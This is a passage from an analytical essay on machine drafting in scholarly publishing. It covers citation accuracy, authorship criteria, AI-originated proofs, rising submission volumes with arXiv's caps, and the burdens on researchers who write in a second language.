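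People also make many citation errors. In a systematic review of quotation accuracy in medicine, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies that compared citing statements with their sources. About 17% of the statements were wrong, and about half of those errors were serious. The error rate did not improve over time. Simkin and Roychowdhury found that the same misprints recur in many reference lists, and estimated in *Read Before You Cite!* (2003) that only about a fifth of the people who cite a paper have read it. This estimate is probably too low, since an author can read a paper and still copy its reference from someone else's list.

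Human authors also publish references that nobody can trace. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in an average of 0.89% of papers a year from 2020 to 2024, and more than half of that period was before ChatGPT existed. The 2025 rate is nearly twice as high. References to plausible but wholly invented papers do seem to be mostly new, since *Testing Our Foundations* could confirm them only in the most recent part of its data.

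If the medical figures are roughly right, a reader of a biomedical article is about 30 times as likely to meet a seriously misused reference (8%) as a fabricated one (0.27%). The comparison is rough because the studies counted different things. Still, a tool that read every source and reduced serious misuse by one percentage point would prevent more errors than fabricated references now add. A tool that misread sources slightly more often than people do would cause more damage than fabricated references, which have attracted most of the attention, and authors who only checked that each paper exists would not notice.

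## Can someone be the author of a text a machine drafted?

If the nap researcher misses an error in a draft that a tool wrote, readers will blame her, because her name is on the paper. Whether she is its author depends on whether "author" means the person who wrote the words, had the ideas, deserves the credit or answers for the result.

In an ordinary single-author paper, one person writes the words, supplies the ideas and answers for both, so nobody has to say which of these they mean by "author." If a tool drafts the discussion section from a bare table, the tool writes the words and supplies the grogginess explanation, while the researcher answers for both. She deserves credit for running the study, but it's unclear how much she deserves for an explanation she only accepted.

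People who disagree about authorship often mean different things by it. Spielauer, who wants papers to record how people understood their subject, cares most about the words, while a journal editor with a correction to publish needs someone who will answer. In *Authorship After Generative AI*, Uebel and Hamamra (2026) call the sovereign writer a Romantic myth, since creative work has always depended on archives, infrastructure and other people's labour. This fairly describes where words and ideas come from, but it doesn't identify the person the editor should contact.

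### What medical journals require of an author

ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires an author to meet all four of its criteria. Suppose the nap researcher supplied the data and approved a finished draft written by a tool.

| Criterion | The researcher | The tool |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial contribution to the design, or to getting, analysing or interpreting the data | Yes, she ran the study | Arguably, since it interpreted the results |
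| Drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content | Only if she reviewed it critically | Yes, it drafted the text |
| Final approval of the published version | Yes | No |
| Agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work | Yes | No |

The second criterion can be met by drafting the text or by reviewing its intellectual content, so she doesn't have to draft anything, but approving the text isn't enough. ICMJE doesn't say how much review is enough. Correcting one number and two typos is little more than proofreading, which ICMJE lists among the activities that do not earn authorship on their own. She has reviewed the intellectual content if she questions the grogginess explanation and rewrites the paragraph around her own.

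If she misses any criterion, ICMJE wants her thanked in the acknowledgments instead, and it lists "collected data" as an example of what to thank people for. The same rules bar the tool from authorship, so the nap paper would have no qualified author. Probably nobody would notice, because ICMJE leaves it to the authors to decide who qualifies and tells editors not to arbitrate.

The criteria also show a gap in how researchers share credit for ideas. If a colleague had suggested grogginess over lunch and helped work it into an interpretation, she might have met the first criterion, and ICMJE says that everyone who meets it should get the chance to help review, draft and approve the paper. When the suggestion comes from a tool, no one else claims a share, so the researcher gets the credit by default. ICMJE tells authors to report AI help with writing in the acknowledgments and AI help with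 data collection, analysis or figures in the methods section, but its examples do not include an interpretation that came from a tool.

### Medical writers and ghostwriters

Medicine already accepts papers whose named authors did not write the first draft. Professional medical writers turn trial results into manuscripts for the researchers who ran the trials, sometimes at a drug company's expense. Writing help alone doesn't make the writers authors under the ICMJE criteria, so the paper should acknowledge them and say what they did. The American Medical Writers Association's *ICMJE Authorship Guidelines and Acknowledging Non-author Contributions* refers medical communicators to the same criteria.

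Suppose a company that sells sleeping pods to hospitals pays a writer to draft the nap paper. The researcher gives the writer her table and notes, argues with him about the discussion section, sends back two drafts and approves the third. The paper names the writer and the company that paid him. Only the researcher is the author, even though the writer wrote most of the sentences.

If the acknowledgment were deleted, the same paper would be ghostwritten, and most researchers would condemn it, even though every sentence about naps would be unchanged. Readers could no longer see that a company that sells pods paid the person who chose what to emphasize.

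A second wrong in ghostwriting is that the named author has often hardly looked at the paper, and acknowledging the writer doesn't fix that. If the researcher had signed the writer's first draft unread, thanking him would have been more honest, but she still wouldn't have met the second criterion.

In *Cheap Words, Expensive Judgment*, Roth uses this second wrong to defend AI help. Roth argues that in ghostwriting one person makes the final judgment while others take the credit or the responsibility, whereas an author who accepts or rejects suggestions keeps all three. This defence works for a researcher who actually judges the suggestions, but it is weaker for one who accepts a whole discussion section because it reads well. It also overlooks the first wrong, since without its acknowledgment the nap paper would be ghostwritten even if she had weighed every sentence.

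Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2026), in *Project Rachel*, take the opposite view and call hidden AI drafting and hidden human ghostwriting identical violations, because both mislead readers about where the ideas came from. Both practices do mislead readers in this way, but they differ in other ways, some of which make AI drafting less objectionable. With AI drafting, no human writer loses credit for their work, and usually no sponsor is paying for a particular emphasis.

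Other differences count against the machine. If an editor suspects that the pod company influenced the nap paper, she can question the writer, who may remember instructions that the researcher would prefer not to mention. If she asks a model why it brought up grogginess, it generates a new answer, which may not match what produced the sentence. A saved record of the conversation can partly replace the writer's account and is more exact than anyone's memory, but the researcher decides whether to keep it and what to show.

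The medical writer also has a duty to be honest. He can refuse to present a handful of medication errors as a safety benefit, and he risks his reputation if he goes along with it. ICMJE advises editors to require written permission from everyone a paper thanks, because readers may take an acknowledgment as an endorsement of the conclusions. The writer can therefore keep his name off a paper he thinks is misleading. A model may also object to a claim if trained to, but it has no career at stake, and thanking it doesn't tell readers that a second person found the paper sound.

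The precedent of the medical writer shows that someone can be the author of sentences she didn't write, but it supports machine drafting less than it first seems to. In the accepted arrangement, the writer also knows the text well and can object to it. When a machine drafts the text, the researcher has to do the writer's checking as well as her own.

### The author as a skilled curator

The philosopher Tiegue Vieira Rodrigues has tried to explain what would make a machine-drafted text the author's own. In *Agency and Epistemic Integrity in Distant Writing*, Rodrigues (2025) describes a person who composes with an LLM ("distant writing") as an "epistemic curator" who is responsible for the knowledge claims in the text. In 2026 Rodrigues developed this idea into the Apt Curation Model.

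The model draws on the work of the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who judges a performance by three standards. An archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target because of that skill. A skilful shot that one gust blows off course and another blows back is accurate and adroit, but it isn't apt, because it hit the target by luck.

Rodrigues applies the same test to texts. The author has to plan the text, refine it in exchanges with the model, verify the model's output, and combine the parts into a whole, but she need not have originated the sentences. If the text is good because she did these things well, it is her achievement. In *Who Is the True Author When Writing with AI?*, Good turns this into a question writers can ask themselves: is the work good because of them and the specific things they did?

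Suppose grogginess really is why the nurses felt no less sleepy. If the researcher keeps that explanation because it sounds right, her paper is accurate by luck. If she looks up how long grogginess lasts after a twenty-minute nap, checks when the nurses filled in their questionnaires, and keeps the explanation because the timing fits, her paper is accurate partly through her skill.

An obvious objection is that nobody can see why a model produced a given sentence, so the author is only lucky if it is true. Rodrigues replies with the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea that one can describe the same system at different levels, depending on the purpose. To judge a claim about naps, the researcher needs evidence about naps. She doesn't need to follow the model's calculations, any more than she needs to follow a colleague's brain activity.

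That seems right, but the model has other difficulties. If a tool gets 99 sentences in 100 right, most of the paper's accuracy comes from the tool, however carefully the author checked it. Rodrigues could answer that those sentences are in the paper only because the author would have removed them if they had failed her checks. This is true only of authors who would have removed them, and AI abstracts received light edits in the trial by Hazra and colleagues, which doesn't suggest especially careful curation.

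The standard also describes good authors better than it describes authors in general. Someone who writes every word of a careless discussion section is still its author, and critics are right to hold her responsible for it. If the definition required skill, she would not count as the author and would escape that responsibility.

Mollema (2026), in *The Apt Curation Model and the Need for More Conceptual Ethics*, praises Rodrigues's article but reads it as conceptual engineering, a proposal about what "author" should mean from now on. Such a proposal needs reasons for adopting the new meaning, and Mollema argues that Rodrigues has not yet weighed the goals behind the curator model against the goals that might favour other concepts of authorship.

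The goals do conflict. A journal that wants someone to answer for a paper could easily adopt the curator model. But a committee choosing between two job candidates wants to know who can come up with explanations, and it can't learn that from the label "apt curator".

Readers can be divided over a paper even when its use of AI is fully disclosed. On his blog, Inframethodology (2025), Basbøll discusses a paper that David Gunkel wrote with a language model. A note on how the text was produced refers to "the Authors", but the published paper names only Gunkel. Basbøll refuses to read it because of what Gunkel thinks the machine's role means for authorship, though Basbøll doesn't object to using a model to stimulate one's thinking. The disclosure gave him enough information to decide, but he could not tell from it whose beliefs he would be correcting if he found a mistake.

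### An AI scholar with a publication list

Monperrus and colleagues wanted to see how scholarly publishing would treat an AI named as the author. They invented Rachel So, whose name is an anagram of "e-scholar", and gave her a Google Scholar profile. Journals and preprint servers do not accept AI authors, so the team put her papers on an ordinary web server, where Google Scholar found them.

At first, a script produced the papers using ScholarQA, a literature-synthesis system. Later, an agent based on Claude 4.5 wrote them, using a database to make sure that every cited work existed. The papers were about ten pages each and covered AI in academic life, a subject the team chose because mistakes were unlikely to hurt anyone. Each included a statement that Rachel So "is an AI scientist".

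More than ten papers appeared from March 2025 onwards. In August a bachelor's thesis at a Swedish university cited one of them, and the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited Rachel So to review a manuscript. The team declined. In November the AI search engine Perplexity ranked one of her papers as its top source on journals' policies for AI-generated content.

This is modest recognition. No journal assessed the papers, and the project followed a single invented scholar for a few months. The search ranking may only mean that few other pages matched the query. The review invitation is more informative, because the journal apparently mistook an online profile for a real person. The team also thinks the student who cited Rachel So probably didn't realize she was invented. The disclosure was in the papers but not on the Google Scholar profile or in citations.

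The project also shows that the AI did only part of an author's work. Monperrus and colleagues chose the subject, decided where to publish and turned down the review. Their own report cites Rachel So's comparison of publishers' guidelines as evidence of what the guidelines say. If that comparison is wrong, a reader can complain only to these researchers, who would have to decide whether to correct it.

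Monperrus and colleagues want publishers to accept AI authorship openly. They suggest reserving ORCID, the standard identifier for researchers, for humans and creating a separate identifier for AI systems, perhaps with separate journals too. An identifier would help readers see who produced a text, but it would not make anyone responsible for it. Claude 4.5 drafted parts of the project's report, yet the byline lists three humans, who state that they take full responsibility.

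### When the machine has the ideas

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI now often supplies the ideas, and people turn them into a paper. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new method for finding minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable that joins a group of towns. The best earlier method without random choices took time proportional to n·α(n), where n is the size of the network and α(n) grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. The new method removes the α(n), which researchers had been trying to do for decades.

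In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes three authors' account of how they reached a result on a problem his wife had spent about two years on. They say the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they then carefully verified the result and simplified and clarified the treatment.

Mathematicians usually give credit mainly to whoever had the idea, and by that measure the paper hardly has a human author. The three people meet most of ICMJE's criteria, though computer scientists are not bound by them. They reviewed the content critically, approved it and can answer for it. Whether they meet the first criterion is doubtful, because it depends on whether checking a proof counts as analysis.

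Their declaration is unusually clear. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which appeared the same month and cites their paper, says that two OpenAI models "assisted with the development of some proofs and with drafting and exposition". A reader can't tell from this whether the models had the central idea or tidied up a minor lemma.

Clarifying a machine's proof can be a real contribution. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen complains that an AI-written proof contains pages of routine setup, while its crucial step appears deep in the paper as if it were obvious. If a human had written it that way, Yuen would suspect an attempt to hide something. Someone who understands the proof well enough to move that step to the front has judged what matters and spared other readers that work.

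OpenAI partly agrees. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published in October, the company described its AI-generated manuscripts as a form of raw research data and asked outside experts to organize groups that would try to understand them. On this view, people who explain a result do some of the work readers expect of an author, even if they didn't discover it.

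The company has also avoided naming individuals. Its paper on the unit-distance problem, Paul Erdős's question about points in the plane, lists only "OpenAI" as author, according to Lance Fortnow's post *Authorship in the AI Age* on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). When the blog named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company deserved the credit. A company can own copyright and declare conflicts of interest, two of the things COPE says an AI cannot do, but listing only the company doesn't tell readers whom to ask about the proof.

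Putting people on the byline can also mislead readers. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes OpenAI's position that claiming human authorship for a wholly AI-generated proof would misrepresent how people and machines had contributed. Journals insist on human authors because someone has to answer for the work, but many readers assume that the people named also had the ideas. Khanna, Putterman and Song took responsibility for their paper by putting their names on it, and used the text to correct the assumption that the ideas were theirs.

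### Earlier work that a draft leaves out

The AI's ideas may rest on other people's. In October OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. It had a committee of five outside experts examine the proof before publication. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills, but that the proof passed stronger tests the committee devised. They also found that the earlier work behind the construction "is not properly credited".

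A proof checker such as Lean can verify each step, but not who thought of it. The committee's statement does not name the neglected researchers or explain whether the model or people at OpenAI failed to mention them. Humans neglect earlier work too. But anyone who adopts a machine's draft also adopts its choice of whom to mention. An omission is harder to spot than a fabricated reference because there is no entry to look up, so the author has to know the field well enough to notice who is missing.

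The committee drew much criticism for holding back the proof while it checked the mathematics and the attribution. It still thinks a short, fixed delay is useful, so that a result can be published with an account of what it establishes. But it decided that physicists should settle such a policy among themselves, and it released OpenAI's remaining material on 25 November, marked as unassessed.

Credit disputes can involve unpublished work. When OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, it faced questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. A reference list could not settle the underlying worry, which Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on their unpublished discoveries.

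### What a limit on drafting would protect

If authors follow a support-only rule, the first wording is their own. This matters wherever readers treat an author's phrasing as evidence of her judgement.

The rule protects ideas much less. It lets the nap researcher ask a tool for criticism, which could include the grogginess explanation, though she might discover that she doesn't believe it while writing it in her own words. Khanna, Putterman and Song could have written every sentence of their paper themselves, and the main ideas would still have come from a machine. The rule also wouldn't have given the researchers behind the Yang–Mills construction the credit they deserved.

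A person can answer for a text without having drafted it, as researchers who work with medical writers do. But the person must understand the text well enough to defend it. Whether that understanding requires drafting is a question about learning, which no definition of authorship can settle. Authorship by itself is therefore a better reason to require critical review than to forbid machine drafting.

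Institutions that care about ideas can make rules about them. PLOS, for example, requires interpretations and conclusions to be the authors' own. Read strictly, this rule would exclude the spanning-tree paper and reward authors who were less candid about a similar one. A journal could instead ask authors where each main idea came from. Khanna, Putterman and Song explained this in only two sentences.

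## What machine drafting does to the volume and quality of the literature

If an AI tool saves one researcher a week of writing, it makes little difference to anyone else, but if thousands of researchers use that week to write another paper, editors have more manuscripts to sort and reviewers have more to read. This can happen even if every author checks the draft and discloses the tool, so drafting with AI may help each author and still leave their field worse off.

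### More manuscripts, and more that editors turn away

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and about 40% a year over the next two. At the earlier pace, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026.

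Journals and publishers report similar surges. At IOP Publishing, which belongs to Britain's Institute of Physics, submissions rose 55% in three years, while the share fit to send to reviewers fell from 63.5% to 44.5%. Yue takes these figures from an October talk by Yang Pingping, the company's publishing director for Asia and the Pacific. Where the company once received 100 manuscripts, about 64 of them fit for review, it now receives 155, about 69 of them fit. So roughly nine-tenths of the increase is manuscripts that never reach a reviewer.

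The journal *Learning, Media and Technology* received about 300 manuscripts five years ago and about 1,300 last year, and it expects more than 2,000 this year. *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles* (Belshaw, 2026) summarizes and criticizes an editorial that the journal's editors published in November about submissions written with LLMs. In *An Explosion of Submissions*, Meijer and Webster (2026) say that submissions to their journal, *Information Polity*, have more than doubled since 2023. At first they took this as a sign that the journal was becoming more attractive.

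Some of this growth has other causes. Yang also mentioned paper mills and manipulated images, which have become harder to recognize. A manuscript that four journals reject counts as a submission at each of them, so journals' totals can rise even if researchers write nothing new. Part of arXiv's growth may reflect a boom in research about AI, since Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions to its AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes a jump in biomedical papers after 2022 mostly to recovery from the pandemic, but associates faster growth in computer science and physics with LLMs.

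### Publish or perish

Belshaw sympathizes with the overwhelmed editors but objects that almost all their remedies fall on individual authors. Academics write so many papers because their careers depend on it, and publishers profit from the volume. The editorial admits that the journal's publisher is "very content with the increase in copy". In Belshaw's view, AI declarations, bans and blacklists relieve editors just enough that nobody changes the incentives.

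Stricter rules may also backfire. The editorial cites an Oxford University Press study in which almost half of authors thought that disclosing AI use counts against them. If editors punish AI use more severely, more of these authors may hide it, and editors may then call for even stricter rules.

The incentives can't explain the timing, though. Academics were already under pressure to publish five years ago, when *Learning, Media and Technology* received 300 manuscripts a year. Since then, producing a manuscript has become much less work. Easier drafting would add few weak papers if nobody gained from publishing them, and the pressure to publish did less damage when each weak paper took weeks to write.

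Belshaw may well be right that changing how universities hire and promote would do more in the long run. But no editorial board can do that alone, as Belshaw concedes, and this one has 2,000 manuscripts to handle this year.

### How much more researchers produce with an LLM

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Science, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues tested whether the researchers who use LLMs are the ones writing more, which totals from arXiv or a journal can't show. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv and SSRN. To find traces of LLMs, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words in the originals with those in the rewrites.

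Kusumegi and colleagues followed 168,553 authors and compared the change in adopters' monthly output with the change among similar researchers who had not adopted LLMs. They counted a researcher as an adopter from the month of her first abstract that showed enough signs of LLM help. They left out papers from core AI fields, which were growing fast anyway.

| Increase in preprints after adoption | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
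|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 37.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

Names and workplaces indicate a person's first language only roughly, but the pattern is what one would expect if LLMs most help people who find writing in English hardest.

The study doesn't prove that LLMs caused the increases. A researcher may start using an LLM because she has a lot to write up, and someone who posts many papers has more chances to be flagged as an adopter. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers choose for themselves whether to use LLMs and that the apparent date of adoption may depend on productivity.

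The study also does not isolate drafting, although its abstract describes scientists as using LLMs "to draft manuscripts". Its detector was trained on human-written abstracts that a model had rewritten, so an author could count as an adopter even if she wrote her whole paper herself and only had a tool polish the abstract.

The size of the increases also suggests that more than faster writing was involved. Suppose writing takes up a share *s* of the time a paper needs, and a tool reduces that time to nothing. Output then grows by a factor of

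1 / (1 − s)

For faster writing alone to raise output by 36.2%, writing must have taken at least 27% of researchers' time. For the 89.3% increase among biologists at Asian institutions, it must have taken at least 47%. That seems high for laboratory researchers, even those writing in a second language. Some of these researchers may have had finished results waiting to be written up, in which case the increase would be partly temporary. They may also have divided their results into more papers or used LLMs for other tasks, such as coding.

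By the same reasoning, machine drafting adds most to the volume of papers where the research itself has come to take little human time. If, to use invented numbers, the nap trial took 500 hours of research and 60 of writing, a tool that saves 50 hours of writing lets the researcher produce about 10% more papers like it. A computational study that agents can run with ten hours of human attention also needs 60 hours of writing. Saving 50 of them cuts the total from 70 hours to 20, so a researcher could produce three and a half times as many. In such cases, it's hard to say whether faster research or faster drafting caused the increase.

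### Why fluent prose tells editors less than it did

An editor with 40 new manuscripts can't study each one in depth, and good writing used to be a rough sign that the author was competent. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether it still is. They measured the complexity of the prose by sentence and word length, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a stand-in for quality.

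Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among preprints without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted ones. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, and in the preprints when they looked at promotional language instead of complexity.

Another example with invented numbers shows why polished prose stops being a sign of careful research. An editor receives 100 manuscripts, half from careful researchers and half from careless ones. Polished prose takes effort and a command of the subject, so 40 of the 50 careful authors manage it and only 10 of the 50 careless ones do. A polished manuscript therefore has an 80% chance of coming from a careful author. Once everyone uses a tool that polishes prose, all 100 manuscripts are polished and the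 chance falls to 50%, the same as for a manuscript picked at random. None of the research has become worse, but the editor can no longer use polish to help identify the careful authors.

This explains why the link between prose and quality would disappear, but not why it would reverse. Careful authors may rewrite more of what a tool gives them, in which case the densest prose among LLM-assisted papers would come from authors who changed the least. Or reviewers may have recognized the style and marked it down, which would make the papers look weaker than they were. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it measures quality by reviewers' decisions.

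Kusumegi and colleagues worry that weak but convincing papers will bury important ideas, and that busy reviewers will resort to judging papers by the author's reputation or university. Judging papers that way would hurt unknown researchers, including many whom LLMs have just helped to write in English.

A support-only rule would do little to make fluent prose a sign of careful work again, because it allows polishing. A careless author could write a clumsy discussion section herself and have a tool make it fluent. Editors could instead ask for evidence beyond the text. Yue quotes Wu Di, an editor at the Chinese journal 科技通报, who now treats a flawless text with missing raw data as a common warning sign. When something looks suspicious, the journal asks for the data, images and analysis code.

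### Whether papers are becoming more alike

Readers also lose something if papers become too similar, even if each one is sound. The change in style is well documented. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and found a turning point in 2024, when vocabulary became more complex and sentence structure simpler. The shift was stronger among scholars in countries where English isn't the native language.

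Bekkerman and colleagues examined the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became markedly more frequent after 2022, including "underscore" and "establish", and 199 became less frequent, including "good" and "happen". Another 71, including "delve", rose in frequency and then fell. Yet the variety of words within a typical passage showed no clear break in 2022 in any of the five disciplines studied.

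The affected words make up about 7% of the common words in the papers Bekkerman and colleagues studied, which is enough for a reader to notice. They call the affected vocabulary negligible because the papers contain tens of millions of different words, but that comparison is too generous, since most of those words are rare.

To see whether topics had narrowed, the researchers drew random pairs of papers from each year and measured how much the terminology in each pair overlapped. The average overlap barely changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science it had been rising steadily since 2015, and the rise slowed slightly after 2021. In biomedicine it rose sharply after 2022, but most of that rise disappeared when the researchers removed standard passages about licensing and contributors' roles.

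This is good evidence that topics had not narrowed broadly by the end of 2025. It is much weaker evidence about what researchers conclude within a topic. Two random papers might be a nap study and a cancer trial, which have little in common anyway, so the average overlap would hardly change if every nap study began to explain its sleepiness scores by grogginess. Fourie worries about this kind of narrowing, in which researchers keep studying the same questions but consider fewer answers.

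The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from a 2026 paper in Nature by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. In 41.3 million papers, they found that scientists who use AI gain individually while the range of topics that science covers shrinks. But they measured the use of AI in research, not in drafting. A biologist who classifies cell images with AI counts as a user even if she writes every word herself, while one who uses an LLM only to write the paper doesn't. A method that needs a lot of data may draw researchers towards questions with plenty of data, and a ban on machine drafting wouldn't change that.

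LLMs may broaden what researchers read. Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopters cited 11.9% more books than before, as well as slightly newer and less famous work. They also found that after Microsoft added GPT-4 to its Bing search engine in February 2023, Bing users opened 26.3% more books on arXiv, compared with people arriving from Google. These results mostly concern finding literature, which a support-only rule would still let LLMs help with.

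Some of the sameness is also older than LLMs. The share of computer-science papers that follow a standard five-section order rose from 25% in 2015 to 55% in 2025, with no visible change in the trend when ChatGPT appeared. Crawley (2026) argues in an angry editorial, *Welcome to the 'Slop-verse'*, that LLMs can imitate scholarly work because academic writing had already become so generic. If so, requiring people to write their own drafts won't bring much variety back unless journals also welcome papers that depart from the template.

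### Banning the kinds of paper that machines write most

arXiv has tried to reduce the load without forbidding machine drafting. Its first major step was the October 2025 rule against unpublished review and position papers in computer science. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, 404 Media reported, and explained that LLMs had made them easy to produce on demand. Moderators would have more time for other papers if they didn't have to assess these.

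Elazar and Antoniak tested the reasoning behind the rule in January 2026. They found that machine text was more common in reviews, as arXiv had said, but computer scientists post far more papers of other kinds. Using a commercial classifier, they estimated that 4,783 LLM-generated reviews and 26,801 other LLM-generated papers appeared in 2025. By that estimate, removing every review would have removed only about 15% of the LLM-generated papers.

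The rule also restricts some fields much more than others. Reviews and position papers make up 49.2% of the papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category but only 2.4% of those in Computer Vision.

"LLM-generated" may be too strong a label for many of these papers. When Elazar and Antoniak ran the classifier on the full text of papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 51% of the reviews and 59% of the other papers. The rest may be human-written papers with machine-written abstracts.

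The comparison is not quite fair to arXiv, because it covers only papers that appeared on the server. Moderators also spend time on papers they reject, and arXiv would not release data on those. If moderators were already rejecting many machine-written reviews, the 15% may understate the work the rule saved. The rule didn't stop the growth in submissions, which reached their record levels a year later.

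### Limiting how many papers people submit

Since 1 October 2026, each person can send arXiv at most two new papers per calendar month and have at most three under consideration at once. Rejected papers count towards the monthly limit. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and that moderators restricted the few people who went far beyond it. AI has removed that limit. The cap is a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use advanced tools.

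The September submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaints about thin papers of narrow scope, "salami papers" that split one study into several articles, and dense AI-written prose. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small proportion of authors submit many of the weak papers. These papers can delay other people's work by days or weeks.

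Avasthi objects that the cap makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. A researcher whose agents run analyses overnight may move from one question to the next in days, and Avasthi considers the results human science because the researcher chose the questions and judged the answers. (Claude organized Avasthi's complaints into a first draft of the post, which Avasthi then argued with and revised.) But a researcher with more than two results a month can combine them into longer papers or publish them elsewhere. Cutts (2026) states the opposing view in its title, *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*.

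A bigger weakness is that the cap applies to the person who submits the paper, not to everyone on the byline. telescoper (2026), who blogs about astronomy, expects large collaborations to avoid it by taking turns submitting. In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have been higher without the cap. But if most of the growth comes from the many authors who now post one extra paper a year, a limit of 24 a year won't slow it.

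A limit on drafting would affect those authors if they obeyed it. It would partly limit quantity, because each paper would again take as long as a person needs to write it. Someone with an automated system like FARS could still let it do the research but would have to write every paper herself, which would limit her output more than arXiv's cap does.

A drafting limit also slows people who weren't adding to the surge in submissions. If the nap researcher would have used a tool to finish one good paper sooner and then spent the time testing her questionnaire, the limit keeps her from running that test and saves reviewers no work. A cap on submissions wouldn't affect her. It wouldn't stop an author from submitting a single careless paper, but it would give people with several thin results a reason to merge them, which arXiv would probably like.

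Neither limit would do much to stop paper mills. A mill sells its papers to many customers, each of whom can submit one under their own name without reaching any cap. These customers already lie about who did the research, so they would hardly hesitate to lie about who wrote the draft. Journals have to catch these papers by checking identities and data.

The NIH limits both the number of grant applications and how much AI can contribute to them. Both limits make sense for a funder, which needs to keep its workload down and to know that the ideas are the applicant's own. A preprint server whose main problem is workload has less reason to ask who wrote the draft.

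Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, would rather have editors judge papers by their quality. In two months, Munger received three requests to review papers that seemed largely or substantially machine-written, with missing or incomplete AI disclosures. The editors replied that they would not act on this, but that Munger could write a critical review. Rejecting such papers for being bad avoids disputes about who wrote them. But someone has to read a paper to find out that it's bad, and when the prose is fluent, that takes longer than it used to.

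## What limits would cost researchers who write in a second language

Editors used to rely on fluent prose to help sort manuscripts, which favoured people who grew up speaking English. Suppose two researchers run equally good nap studies, one in Manchester and one in Porto. The researcher in Porto needs weeks longer to write hers up in English, and an editor may still reject it for its language. Neither problem has anything to do with her evidence, so a tool that removes them lets good work through without lowering the standard of evidence.

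The fairness argument for AI writing tools is that limits would disadvantage researchers who write in a second language. *Science over language* objects that journals reject papers for their English rather than their scientific merit. *AI in transplantation* attributes this to an old assumption that fluent English reflects good scholarship.

The argument works best against rejection, because editors who reject papers for their English lose strong and weak ones alike. Extra writing time does a different kind of damage. Roughly, a researcher writes up a result if

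v > c + ℓ

where v is what the paper is worth to her, c is the ordinary effort of writing it and ℓ is the extra effort of writing in English. For a native speaker, ℓ is zero. Removing ℓ adds the papers whose value lies between c and c + ℓ. It's unfair that only second-language writers have to drop these papers, but they are also the ones their authors value least. A tool that removes the language cost will therefore add some modest papers to reviewers' piles as well as rescue good ones.

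### What writing in English costs

The best baseline is a survey from 2021, before ChatGPT. *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2023) reports responses from 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities, grouped by their country's general level of English. Except for the figures on revision, the table covers people who had published only one paper in English.

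| | Native English speakers | Moderate-proficiency countries | Low-proficiency countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to write a first draft | – | 50.6% | 29.8% |
| Extra time to read a paper | – | 46.6% | 90.8% |
| Have had a paper rejected because of its English | 14.4% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| Reviewers or editors often ask them to improve their English | 3.4% | 42.5% | 42.6% |

Second-language writers estimated that they would write faster in their own language than native English speakers do in English, so they don't seem to be slower writers in general. The difference in writing time disappeared among experienced researchers, but Amano and colleagues suspect that many people who struggled with English had already left research. The survey covers one field and relies on what researchers remember, including why a journal rejected their work.

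*Language, economic and gender disparities widen the scientific productivity gap* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2025) uses the same survey to compare how many papers researchers publish. Early- and mid-career researchers who weren't native English speakers had published more papers in all languages combined than native speakers had. The count doesn't measure quality, but it suggests that these researchers had plenty of results to report.

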